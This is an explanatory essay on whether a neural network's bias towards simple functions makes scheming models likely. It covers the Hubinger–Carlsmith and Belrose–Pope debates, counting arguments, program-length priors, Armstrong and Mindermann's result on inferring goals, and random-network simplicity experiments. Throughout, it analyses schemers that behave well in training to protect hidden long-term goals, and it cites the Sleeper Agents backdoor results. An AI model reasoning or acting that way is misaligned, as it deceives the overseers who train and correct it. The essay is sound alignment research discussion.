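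The argument depends on the order in which a model acquires its abilities. If it understands the intended goal before it has any strong goal of its own, training doesn't favor building a separate proxy. A rough understanding may be enough. A model that pursues its best idea of what the developers want can't scheme against that idea, because it has not detected any difference between its goal and what they want. When its mistakes reduce its reward, training improves the idea and the goal together.

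Long-term goals may be hard to acquire because SGD makes small changes that help immediately. A goal with a slightly longer time horizon may make the model worse at its present task without the horizon being long enough to make scheming worthwhile, in which case training would select against the goal.

Hubinger agrees that training could replace a proxy with a pointer. In *Sticky goals* he says it is quite unclear whether training would do this or turn the proxy into a long-term goal. One experiment he proposes would train an agent in Minecraft to build diamond houses in a particular area. Developers would then lock it out of the area and reward it only for collecting diamonds. In periods without reward, they would let it back in and see whether it built houses. If it did, training had probably kept the old goal and made diamonds a means to it. One commenter was happy to bet at 10 to 1 that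 the agent would mostly not build houses.

All of this assumes high path dependence, whereas the simplicity argument assumes the opposite.

### Whether a schemer would keep its goal

Simplicity might even work against a schemer after it has formed. Hubinger argued in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that a schemer's goal stops changing once the scheming begins, except through regularisation (penalties such as weight decay). Schemers with different goals, such as making paperclips or collecting stamps, behave identically in training, so reward doesn't lead SGD to change either goal.

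That exception could be important. If "make staples" takes fewer bits to encode than "make paperclips", the penalty might slowly shift a schemer from one goal to the other. Dropping the separate goal might be simpler still. A schemer reasons from paperclips to the need for high reward, and from there to good behaviour. A model that wanted only high reward could skip the first step, and it would behave well as long as the reward matched what the developers intended. Even a small penalty for the extra goal could add up over a million training episodes.

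The same dispute applies to whether the separate goal adds complexity. Hubinger holds that a model needs no additional complexity to work out that it should deceive, since any general planner with a long-term goal would reach that conclusion. On his view, the schemer concludes each time that it should want high reward, so training could not keep that desire while discarding the rest of the schemer. Making high reward the goal would require a new pointer in the parameters. It is also uncertain whether shrinking the parameters would favour goals that are short to describe.

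Carlsmith also argues that a schemer has less reason to behave well to protect its goal if it knows that training will simplify that goal however well it behaves. Hubinger suggested to him that the model might still behave well, reasoning that it could turn out to be the one with the simplest goal and that such a model would need a good training score to survive. Carlsmith wasn't persuaded, because a model that can tell its goal isn't the simplest already knows it isn't that model.

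### Simplicity beside selection by reward

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris give simplicity a smaller role in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). They treat priors over motivations as one factor alongside selection by reward, in which a motivation gains influence when the behaviour it produces does well in training. A motivation with a low prior can therefore gain more influence than a simpler one that gets less reward.

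Selection can make up a large difference quickly. Suppose each training update increases one motivation's influence by 1% relative to another's. The first would overcome a 50-bit disadvantage in about 3,500 updates, because 1.01³⁵⁰⁰ is roughly 2⁵⁰.

Reward may also favour motivations that are useful in many settings. A comment on *Physics of RL*, which formalises some of these dynamics in a toy model, gives reward-seeking as an example. If training covers many kinds of task and learning transfers between them, every task reinforces a habit of reasoning about reward. A model with this habit might also improve faster, since thinking about reward could lead it to try strategies it would otherwise have missed. *Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes reward-seeking as a simple goal that avoids unnecessary instrumental reasoning. On that account, simplicity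 and selection could both favour a reward-seeker over a schemer.

Hubinger's argument assumes models that earn exactly the same reward. Selection can't separate such models, so the outcome depends on the prior, and even a few bits could matter if the prior falls steeply with complexity. But the rewards have to be almost identical. In the illustration above, an advantage of 0.01% per update would outweigh 50 bits after about 350,000 updates.

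*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI system's motivations might change as the system reflects on them. A motivation selected during training, whether through simplicity or reward, might not be the one that guides the system later.

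## The view that the bias selects behaviour, not goals

Hubinger and Carlsmith disagree about how many bits it takes to specify a goal, but both calculate as if a network's goal were a separate part that could be measured on its own. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) reject that assumption in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. On their view, training shapes what a network does, and a goal is a description that people attach to the behaviour afterwards. If they are right, researchers can use a bias towards simple functions to predict how a network will behave, but they have to base any prediction about its goal on that predicted behaviour.

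### An argument that would predict overfitting

Belrose and Pope's main target is the counting argument, according to which we should expect schemers because so many different goals would give a model a reason to scheme. They construct an argument of the same form about overfitting, where a network fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything outside the training set. By this reasoning, training should nearly always produce a network that overfits, because there are more ways to overfit than to generalise.

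They apply this to a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 10,000² = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from problems to sums is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has about 430 million digits. The training set contained 992 problems, and the number of functions that get all of them right still has about 430 million digits. If those functions were equally likely, the network would have a 1 in 19,999 chance (about 0.005%) of getting each new problem right, but such networks do generalise to new problems.

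Belrose and Pope argue that real networks can represent functions that generalise badly. They cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a reward for failing on held-out examples. The resulting networks classified nearly all the training examples correctly but scored below 53% on the test set, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though many of the bad networks lay close by in parameter space.

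Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no known reason to favour one. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides the outcomes. Someone could put the chance of a schemer at one half, because a model either schemes or doesn't, or at nearly one, because schemers can have so many goals.

Carlsmith replied in the comments that people still need some way to reason when they know very little. If Bob ate out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, it seems sensible to put a substantial probability on Chinese. Learning that Bob also played golf, even though the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, shouldn't change that estimate much. Carlsmith thought that overfitting had likewise been a reasonable worry before anyone had run the experiments. He was more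 interested in why networks don't overfit. If it is because they favour simple functions, then the simplicity argument replaces the counting argument, and the question becomes whether schemers are simple.

Belrose and Pope also offer a parallel to the simplicity argument. In it, a network that overfits could return the same answer to every problem outside the training set, which is simpler than adding. Carlsmith doubted this parallel, and a rough calculation supports him. A network that added correctly on exactly 992 randomly chosen problems and returned 0 for the other 99,999,008 would need about 18,000 bits to record which 992 they were, while a network that added on every problem would not need that list.

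### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Many programs compute the same function, and he thinks they should have counted programs. He compares a program of n bits with one that uses 2n bits for its core logic and another m bits to specify what it does on unseen inputs. There are 2ᵐ ways to fill in those last bits, so counting possible behaviours makes the longer program look more likely.

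A computer that reads an endless string of random bits runs the short program whenever the first n bits are right, which happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ. It runs some version of the longer program whenever the first 2n bits are right, which happens with probability 2⁻²ⁿ. If n is 100, the short program is 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as all the versions of the longer one combined. Counting programs therefore predicts that a learner will find the general pattern instead of memorising.

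Hubinger then counts schemers in the same way. Let a be the number of bits in the simplest aligned objective, l the minimum number for any long-term objective, and b the number of extra bits needed to specify a particular one. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the aligned objective is simpler than any schemer's complete objective (a < l + b), but he assumes that l < a. The bits after the first l only determine which long-term objective the model has, and any of those objectives would lead it to scheme. The schemers' total probability is therefore proportional to 2⁻ˡ, compared with 2⁻ᵃ for the aligned model.

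If l is 30, b is 20 and a is 40, the aligned model is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as any one schemer. But there are 2²⁰ schemers, so together they are 1,024 times as likely as the aligned model. Comparing only the simplest member of each class, as Hubinger did in his 2022 talk, would favour the aligned model.

A commenter pointed out that Hubinger's argument allows for only one objective that performs well without scheming. A capable model might represent many things that are almost perfectly correlated with reward, and could aim at any of them. With 1,024 such objectives of 40 bits each, the odds of scheming would be even. Hubinger agreed that he had assumed this and said he had chosen the simplest version he could formalise.

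Belrose answered that none of this is evidence about neural networks. She argued that a prior which halves with each extra bit builds in a strong assumption about which programs are likely, so it isn't neutral. She also saw no reason for conclusions about idealised computers to carry over to deep learning. Training adjusts the parameters of a network whose size and running time the developers have already fixed, and it never chooses the length of a program. Belrose granted that the prior over programs might favour schemers, and she took this as a reason not to use it as a model of real training.

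Hubinger compared his formalism to a proof checker, which catches invalid steps but can't show that the assumptions are true. He said he would happily count a network's parameter settings instead, but he didn't think anyone understood parameter space well enough. He also drew the opposite lesson from networks' failure to overfit. He argued that they seem to learn simple strategies that account for a lot of data, and that deception might be one of these. He would be much less worried about deception if networks usually memorised their data.

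The two sides are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had read a draft of the post, thought its best point was that one should count parameter settings rather than functions, and Hubinger agreed. Belrose does not treat either functions or parameter settings as equally likely. She would weight each parameter setting by its probability at initialisation, which is how Valle Pérez and colleagues define the prior over functions. One would then compare the total prior probability of the settings that fit the training data and produce a scheming model with that of the settings that fit the data and produce a model that doesn't scheme. Neither side had an estimate of how these totals compare.

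Hubinger uses program length instead of an estimate, which is a good guide only if the probability of a network's function falls at a similar rate. Belrose and Pope point to biases that other researchers have found in networks. Networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. Deep networks also behave like collections of shallower ones, in which a schemer's chain of if-then reasoning would be hard to carry out. A commenter replied that this might apply to a single pass through a network, but language models already reason in long chains over many passes.

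Hubinger also cited his *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which researchers trained language models to deceive. Later safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. He first said this disproved the idea that training would naturally remove such reasoning, then weakened his claim to say it was strong evidence against the idea. Turner thought it was very weak evidence about schemers, because deception that researchers train directly may be stored differently from deception that a model works out as a means to some other goal.

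Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, which seems much too confident. Their comparison with overfitting removes one reason to expect schemers, but justifying a low probability requires evidence that training disfavours them, and their post discusses that only briefly.

### Whether there are goals to count

Belrose and Pope have a further objection, which would apply even if the principle of indifference were sometimes reasonable. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests using the principle only for fundamental variables, the ones that explain the others. A goal would be such a variable if a network had a "goal slot" whose contents determined everything it did, and one could then spread probability over the possible contents. Belrose and Pope call this picture goal realism. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that a network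 learns many rules of thumb for different situations, which people may find it convenient to summarise as a goal.

They doubt that training would produce a goal slot, since a planner that could serve any goal would have to keep much information that it never uses for its current goal. Training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that evolution also shaped whole organisms at once, and they turned out very modular.

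Even an explicit objective inside a system may describe its behaviour badly. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes several plans for an operation, a second network estimates how likely each is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If it considered vastly more plans, it would probably find one that exploited the second network's mistakes, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever instead of operating. Belrose and Pope don't expect it to start blackmailing the hospital's managers. The plan it picks depends on which plans the language model tends to propose and how the second network scores unusual ones, so saying that the system has the goal of avoiding lawsuits adds little.

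Belrose and Pope also discuss an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor about frogs. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black dots catch the same number of flies wherever the dots are flies. Fodor concluded that natural selection couldn't determine whether a frog was aiming at flies or at dots. They answer that there is no such precise fact to determine. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behaved well in the situations they were likely to meet, and training only has to do the same for networks.

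That reply works less well for the greenhouse robot, which probably encountered only dry, drooping plants until the firm moved it. When a commenter made a similar point, Belrose said the shift from training to use is usually mild and that developers keep retraining their models on new data. The commenter compared this to training a tank detector on photographs in which every tank appears by day and every empty forest by night. Even someone with no prior suspicion of the network could worry that it had learned to detect daylight rather than tanks. Goal reductionism doesn't remove the difficulty here, because training has left the behaviour undetermined as well as the goal.

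The view also has trouble accounting for people, whose goals seem to explain their behaviour. Carlsmith notes that he buys a plane ticket to New York because he wants to go there and can represent how the ticket gets him there. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, adds that some change to a person's brain would presumably make them pursue something else while leaving them just as capable.

Greenblatt also describes a simple design in which counting goals would make sense. The network predicts the consequences of many possible actions, and a small set of weights turns each prediction into a score. Training adjusts only those weights. If the model understands its training, two kinds of weight settings would earn high reward. The first kind makes the scores track reward almost perfectly. The second makes the model care mainly about some long-run outcome and seek high reward in training to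 protect it. Since the network has to predict many long-run outcomes but only needs to represent reward once, he thinks the second kind could take up more of the space of possible settings. He presents this as a rough guess, and it depends on his assumption that the network has a separate component for goals.

### From a simple goal to a simple policy

If the prior is over functions, a goal affects it only through the policy. Write K(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of x, and let the planner be everything that turns a goal into actions, including the agent's world model. The complexity of the policy then has an upper limit:

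K(policy) ≤ K(planner) + K(goal) + constant

To see why, take the shortest program for the planner and the shortest program for the goal, and add an instruction to run the first on the second. This makes a complete program for the policy, so the policy's shortest program can't be longer than this one. The constant covers the instruction and, in careful versions of the argument, some way of marking where each program ends. It depends on the reference machine but not on the particular planner or goal.

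A greenhouse robot with a 5,000-bit planner and a 40-bit goal therefore has a policy of at most 5,040 bits, plus the constant. A simple planner and a simple goal always give a simple policy, but a simple policy can also come from a complex goal.

A more complicated goal can produce a simpler policy. For example, an agent's goal might be to reach the cheese in a maze. A slightly longer goal adds a penalty for each step that is greater than the value of the cheese. The best policy for this longer goal is to stand still, which takes only a few bits to write down, whereas the best policy for the shorter goal has to work for every maze.

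A goal can also be far more complicated than the behaviour it produces. A robot might store all 400 bits of the head gardener's preferences but only be able to open or close one valve. If leaving the valve open best satisfies every preference, the robot's policy is the same as that of a robot with no goal whose valve is stuck open.

Rearranging the bound does give one result in the other direction:

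K(goal) ≥ K(policy) − K(planner) − constant

If a policy is much more complex than the planner, the goal must supply the remaining complexity. But when the planner contains most of what the agent knows, it is likely to be about as complex as the policy, or more so, and the comparison then puts no useful lower limit on the goal's complexity.

This affects Hubinger's three-class analysis, in which only the difference between the goals counts. A prior over functions depends on the shortest program that computes each policy, and that program may have no separate goal. If the shortest programs for two policies are at most 5,040 and 5,400 bits long, their lengths needn't differ by 360 bits, and the policy with the higher limit could be the simpler one.

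### A planner as a compressed policy

There is still good reason to expect planners with goals, because a search procedure can be a compressed version of the policy it carries out. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, listing every turn in a long maze takes many bits, while a general procedure for solving mazes takes fairly few. Strong enough pressure towards short descriptions might produce an agent that could solve any maze, even if it had trained on only one.

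The case for search gets stronger as tasks vary. Hubinger and colleagues suppose that training has a total of P bits of optimisation to spend on N situations, each of which needs its own policy. Building a system that can do x bits of searching for itself uses up f(x) of the total. Training divides the remainder among the situations, but the system can use its full searching ability in each one, so the total for each situation is

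(P − f(x)) / N + x

If training can apply P = 1,000 bits of optimisation, and building a system that can do 20 bits of searching uses 400 of them, then with 10 situations each gets 100 bits without a searcher and 80 with one. With 100 situations, the figures are 10 and 26. Search becomes worthwhile once there are more than 20 situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. They also note that search is unnecessary in noughts and crosses, because a few rules are enough to play it perfectly.

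Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, lends some support. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) set out the problem and described all the reward functions for which a given policy would be optimal. They called the reward function, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains why the reward function is more transferable. A small change in the surroundings, such as a more slippery floor, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function still describes what the agent should achieve.

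A reward function produces no behaviour without a planner. "Get the cheese" is a succinct definition of a task for someone who already knows how to solve mazes, and in inverse reinforcement learning the researchers usually supply the planning method. A network has to store its own planner. Ng and Russell also made a weaker claim, quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that the reward function "often" gives a much more parsimonious description of behaviour. Whether this holds for a network depends on how much complexity the planner adds and how many situations the network uses it in.

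### Cheese in the top right corner

Some invented bit counts illustrate this for a maze agent. A lookup table takes 50 bits for each maze. The rule "always take the passage that leads most directly to the top right" takes 60 bits. A planner that can read any maze and find a route takes 600 bits, plus 12 bits for the goal "top right corner" or 20 bits for the goal "cheese". If a rule or a planner fails to reach the cheese in a training maze, the agent must store that maze's route as an exception, which takes another 50 bits.

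In open mazes, the rule reaches the corner. In winding mazes, it runs into a dead end.

| Training mazes | Lookup table | Fixed rule | Planner, "top right corner" | Planner, "cheese" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 open maze, cheese in the corner | **50** | 60 | 612 | 620 |
| 10 open mazes, cheese in the corner | 500 | **60** | 612 | 620 |
| 1,000 open mazes, cheese in the corner | 50,000 | **60** | 612 | 620 |
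| 10 mazes, half of them winding, cheese in the corner | 500 | **310** | 612 | 620 |
| 1,000 mazes, half of them winding, cheese in the corner | 50,000 | 25,060 | **612** | 620 |
| 1,000 mazes, half of them winding, cheese in the corner in only 100 | 50,000 | 47,560 | 45,612 | **620** |

(In the last row, half of the 100 mazes with cheese in the corner are open, so the rule needs 950 exceptions.)

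With enough mazes of the same kind, the lookup table becomes longer than the rule, which takes 60 bits whether there are ten open mazes or ten million. The rule stops being the shortest option only when the mazes vary in a way it doesn't cover. If half are winding, the planner becomes shorter once there are more than 22 mazes.

The simplicity of the goal decides the result only in the fifth row, where both planners do equally well in training and the one that heads for the corner is 8 bits shorter. If each bit halves the probability, that planner is 2⁸ = 256 times as likely as the other, and it will ignore the cheese when someone moves it. In the second and third rows, an agent that follows the rule will also ignore the cheese. It would look as though it had a proxy goal, but it has no goal and would get stuck in a winding maze. In the last row, training has separated the two goals, and the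 intended one is favoured by about 45,000 bits.

The table counts all of the planner's bits towards a single task. If the agent also had to plan deliveries and navigate buildings, it would need most of those 600 bits anyway. A maze goal would then add only 12 or 20 bits, fewer than the rule requires even in open mazes. The compression argument is therefore more persuasive for general systems than for agents that learn one game.

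Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't depend on how long a program takes to run. A short program that searches through millions of routes counts as just as simple as one of the same length that answers at once, but a network that does a fixed amount of computation for each action can't run the search. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to favour rules that training has worked out in advance. They also conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can never be an optimiser. If networks favour small circuits rather than short programs, the bias towards simplicity could make them less likely to learn goals.

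### Recovering a goal from behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that looking for the simplest planner and goal that would produce an agent's policy doesn't reveal the agent's goal, even when the entire policy is known.

A milder version of the problem was already known. Several reward functions can have the same best policy, so even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour may not reveal which one it has (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). Watching a rational agent in enough different environments can remove much of this uncertainty. Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption that the agent is rational. They were thinking of people, who make systematic mistakes, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

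A planner p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p that makes (p, R) compatible with π, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return π.

That alone isn't surprising, and one would expect a preference for simple pairs to rule out such tricks. But three of the tricks are very simple. Applied to the greenhouse robot, they are:

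- a planner with all the robot's watering habits built in, which ignores its goal, together with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes whatever action scores highest at that moment, together with a reward of 1 for each action the robot in fact takes and 0 for any other;
- a planner that takes whatever action scores lowest, together with the same rewards made negative.

Hubinger and colleagues meant the second kind of reward when they said that even a bottle cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

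These pairs are simple because, in any reasonable programming language, a short program can build each of them from the simplest pair (p, R) that gives the policy. The program runs p on R to get the policy, which is the same step that gives the bound on a policy's complexity, and then turns the policy into one of the three pairs above. If the program takes at most c bits, each of the three pairs is at most c bits longer than the simplest pair.

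Armstrong and Mindermann prove a similar result for reversed goals. Reversing both the sign of the reward and the planner's response to it leaves the policy unchanged and adds very little complexity. A robot that wants healthy plants and is good at getting them is about as simple as a robot that wants dead plants but is bad at getting them in a way that produces the same behaviour. The result depends on measuring complexity in a "reasonable" language, because one could invent a language in which the sensible pair of planner and reward took a single bit and every other pair took millions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that nobody has settled what "reasonable" means.

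Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments in support, that for people the sensible pair is much more complicated than the other three. It would have to specify how much each bias affects each decision, including why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to specify what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone inferring a person's preferences needs assumptions about what is rational or valuable, and that these assumptions can't be derived from behaviour.

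The conjecture looks weaker for a small trained agent. The maze planner with the goal "cheese" takes 620 bits, and that may well be the shortest way to produce its policy. The three artificial pairs would then have to contain the same 620 bits plus some extra code, which the theorem guarantees only to be short. If the extra code took 10 bits, a prior that halved with each bit would still favour the sensible pair by 1,024 to 1. But several of the differences between goals in this debate are no larger than 10 bits, so the choice of programming language could easily decide which goal counts as simpler.

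The theorem also concerns an observer who sees only behaviour. A network carries out one particular computation, and researchers can examine its parameters. If they found a part that proposed routes and another that scored them by distance from the cheese, they would have evidence about its goal that they could not get from the policy alone. The theorem does not show that networks lack goals, or that training tends to produce the three artificial pairs. Reversing both signs also matters less inside a network, since searching for the highest score and searching for the lowest negated score are practically the same computation.

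The theorem undermines the inference from simple functions to simple goals, because P(f) is the same for pairs that give the same policy. A preference for one pair over another would have to come from how much of parameter space each kind of computation takes up, and P(f) adds those regions together.

Belrose and Pope say that a difference in goals would have no practical consequences if it made no difference to behaviour in any scenario. This is true while the network stays the same, but further training may change two networks in different ways if they compute the same function with different parameters. For example, an agent that searches for routes and scores them by their distance from the cheese would get better at reaching it if developers improved the search. An agent that stored the same behaviour as a long list of rules would have no search to improve.

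## Do untrained networks favour simple functions?

The inference from simple functions to simple goals starts with the claim that untrained networks favour simple functions. Much of the case for this claim comes from physicists at Oxford. They began with a general argument that random inputs tend to produce simple outputs, which applies to RNA folding as well as to neural networks.

### A ceiling on probability

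The argument adapts an older result about computers that run random programs. A universal computer that reads random bits, as in Hubinger's reply to Belrose and Pope, runs a given K-bit program with probability 2⁻ᴷ. An output whose shortest program is K bits long therefore appears at least that often. Leonid Levin proved that it can't appear much more often, even though longer programs may produce it too.

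Most processes in nature and engineering are not universal computers. In *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) derived a weaker result that covers many of them. They consider a map f from a finite set of inputs to outputs, and write P(x) for the probability that a randomly chosen input gives the output x. For a neural network, the inputs to this map are parameter settings and the outputs are the functions the network computes.

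The derivation identifies an output by its place in a list of all outputs and their probabilities. If the computer already has f and the size of the input set, n, a short program can produce this list, however long, by running f on every input and counting how often each output appears.

We can lay the outputs end to end along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a segment as long as its probability. The binary digits of a point inside a segment are enough to identify its output, and longer segments need fewer digits. An output x with probability P(x) needs about 1 − log₂ P(x) digits, so one with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or roughly one in a thousand, needs 11.

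The program and the digits together describe x, so the shortest description of x can't be longer than the two combined:

K(x | f, n) ≤ 1 − log₂ P(x) + constant

Here K(x | f, n) is the length of the shortest program for x on a computer that already has f and n. Rearranging gives a ceiling on the probability:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x | f, n) + constant)

If f has a short description, having it for free saves few bits, so the ordinary complexity K(x) can replace K(x | f, n). No program can compute K(x), so Dingle and colleagues put an estimate K̃(x) in its place, usually Lempel-Ziv complexity, and let two constants absorb the errors:

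P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) + b)

The constants depend on the map but not on x. Dingle and colleagues call this last form an ansatz, or educated guess, which they then compared with data. It fitted well for RNA folding, a model of the body's daily rhythms, a model of financial trading and a set of rules for drawing plants.

### What the ceiling leaves open

A map with no bias can obey this formula. If 2¹²⁸ outputs are equally likely, each has a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, and the formula's upper bound is expected to be at least about that high even for the most complicated output. The formula therefore can't show that a map favours some outputs over others. As Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, it only describes the form the bias will take if there is one.

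Dingle and colleagues list five conditions for expecting simple outputs to dominate:

- The map's own description is short compared with that of a typical output.
- There are many more inputs than outputs, so that some outputs can take a larger share than others.
- There are many possible outputs.
- The map is nonlinear.
- The map does not mostly produce strings like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but compression software can't shorten.

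Dingle and colleagues also built a map that breaks the first condition. It multiplies a string of 32 bits by a 32 × 32 table of random entries, each 1 or −1, and records only whether each result is negative. More than half the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, so the map was strongly biased, but its common outputs were no simpler than its rare ones. The table takes 1,024 bits to write down and an output takes only 32, so which outputs are common depends on the table's particular random entries. When they built the table by repeatedly shifting a single simple row, the common outputs were simple.

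A neural network looks more like the second case. Its parameters may be random, but they are the inputs to the parameter-function map. The map itself is the network's design, which has a short description.

The formula also sets no lower limit on probability, so a simple output can be rare. Most randomly chosen inputs give outputs whose probability is near the upper limit, but most distinct outputs may fall far below it. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that the outputs further below the limit come from simpler sets of inputs. Since few inputs are simple, these outputs can account for only a little of the total probability. Nobody has a complete account of which maps favour simple outputs, and *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* describes the question as open.

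### Ten billion random networks

We therefore need experiments to find out whether neural networks have the bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues first checked that their seven-input network could express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They then drew its parameters at random up to 10¹⁰ times and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many times. If every function were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in 10¹⁰ draws would be less than one in a billion billion.

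They ranked the functions from most to least common. The probabilities closely followed Zipf's law, a pattern also familiar from the frequencies of words in a language. For the function at rank r, it gives

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (89r)

The most common function then has a probability of about 1.1%, the second most common has half that, and the last has about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹. The claim that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude comes from this range. Ten billion draws can't reveal probabilities much below 10⁻¹⁰, so the experiment covered only about eight of those orders. The rest is extrapolation, though the formula's good fit is more impressive because it has no adjustable parameters.

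If the law holds for all 3 × 10³⁸ functions, the million most common receive about 16% of the probability. Yet half of all draws would give a function outside the 2⁶⁴ most common. A network can be much more likely to compute any particular simple function than any particular complicated one, and still compute a complicated function more often than not.

To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 outputs, with the inputs in numerical order, and counted the distinct pieces that a Lempel-Ziv algorithm needs to rebuild it. Among the functions from 10⁸ draws, all the common ones had low complexity. They found a similar pattern when they counted the operations in a short logical formula for the function, or measured how often its output changed when they flipped an input bit. These measures don't always agree, which matters when describing what the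 networks are biased towards. The choice of parameter distribution made very little difference.

The number of layers had some effect. Going from no hidden layers to two made complicated functions more common, probably because the smallest networks can't express many of them. Adding more layers beyond two shifted the distribution back towards simple functions. Fink reports a similar trend in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* for a more abstract machine, in which every node computes a true-or-false function of all the nodes below it. As he adds layers, the distribution of outputs becomes exponentially biased towards simple ones.

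Counting how often each function appears doesn't work for larger networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues also tested a four-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. A function here is a way of sorting those images into two groups. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such functions, so no sample would contain the same one twice.

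They calculated the probabilities instead. The outputs of an extremely wide random network follow a Gaussian process, so their joint distribution is a many-dimensional bell curve whose shape one can work out from the network's design. On sets of ten images of handwritten digits, where counting is still possible, the calculation agreed very well with the counts from a fully connected network. The critical sample ratio is the share of images whose label changes if one alters the image slightly. For 250 random draws of the convolutional network, the calculated probability fell steadily as this ratio rose.

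The evidence for large networks is less direct because it depends on an approximation and measures only sensitivity, whereas the evidence for the small network also included a measure of compression. A separate calculation that uses neither measure also suggests a bias towards simple functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated the prior probability that a network would assign the correct labels to its training images. As they replaced more of those labels with random ones, the probability fell by many orders of magnitude.

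### Whether the result is trivial

Carlsmith suspected that the theoretical bound is almost uninformative. The derivation uses a code that gives short names to probable outputs, so an output counts as simple because it is probable. This works for any distribution over parameters, so we can't learn much about a particular one from it. He saw a parallel in the idea that short programs deserve more probability than long ones. The probabilities on an infinite list of programs have to shrink eventually, or they would add up to more than 1. He admitted that he hadn't looked into the result in depth.

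He is right about the first part of the derivation. For example, a machine might print one particular string of 128 random-looking bits half the time. Anyone who has the machine can specify that string with two bits, so the string is "simple" given the machine, and the machine satisfies the bound on K(x | f, n).

Without the machine, the string still takes about 128 bits to describe, so a description of the machine must contain roughly that much information. The bound requires the map itself to be simple, which excludes such cases and makes the bound a claim about an independent kind of simplicity.

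The condition probably does not hold for a network as small as the one in the experiment. As the number of inputs grows, the description of the network's design grows much more slowly than the description of a typical function, so the design of a large enough network is relatively simple. But with seven inputs, no function needs many more than 128 bits to describe, and a program that sets up and evaluates the network could easily be longer than that in an ordinary programming language. The unknown constant could then be larger than every difference in complexity that the bound is supposed to explain. Dingle and colleagues are themselves surprised that their formula works so well for small systems.

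The measurements don't have this problem. The algorithm that computes Lempel-Ziv complexity uses only the string of outputs, with no information about the network or its parameters. The common functions could have been hard to compress. In the random table, for example, the common outputs were no simpler than the rest. Carlsmith also found these experiments more substantive than the bound.

### Lopsided and insensitive functions

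Untrained networks could appear to favour simple functions partly because they tend to give the same output for most inputs. A function that returns 0 for nearly every input, for example, compresses well and so counts as simple. Entropy, the usual measure of this imbalance, is 0 when all the outputs are the same and 1 when half are zeros and half are ones. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* finds that untrained networks do favour low-entropy functions.

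Such a preference alone could create an enormous range of probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a random network was equally likely to return each number of ones from 0 to 128. Only one function has no ones, so its probability would be 1/129. About 2.4 × 10³⁷ functions have exactly 64 ones, and they would share a total probability of 1/129. The function that always returns 0 would be 37 orders of magnitude more likely than the average balanced function, even if the network had no further preference among functions with the same number of ones.

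There is some evidence that networks favour simple functions even among those with the same entropy. The string 101010… has maximum entropy because it has equal numbers of zeros and ones, but it compresses to almost nothing. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks on target functions with equal numbers of zeros and ones, the networks made fewer mistakes on new inputs if the target was simple. That experiment involves training, so it is only indirect evidence about the prior.

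De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved a result about how many bits of an input one has to flip before a random network changes its classification. The networks sort strings of n bits into two classes, and the main case uses the activation function ReLU. An activation function is the rule a unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs, and ReLU replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged.

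When a random ReLU network sorts strings of n bits into two classes, the nearest string in the other class is on average at least √(n / (2π ln n)) bit flips away for large n. If the bits are chosen at random, the number of flips needed to change the class grows in proportion to n.

| | Random ReLU network | Function chosen uniformly at random |
|---|---|---|
| Flips to the nearest string in the other class | about 5 or more | 1 |
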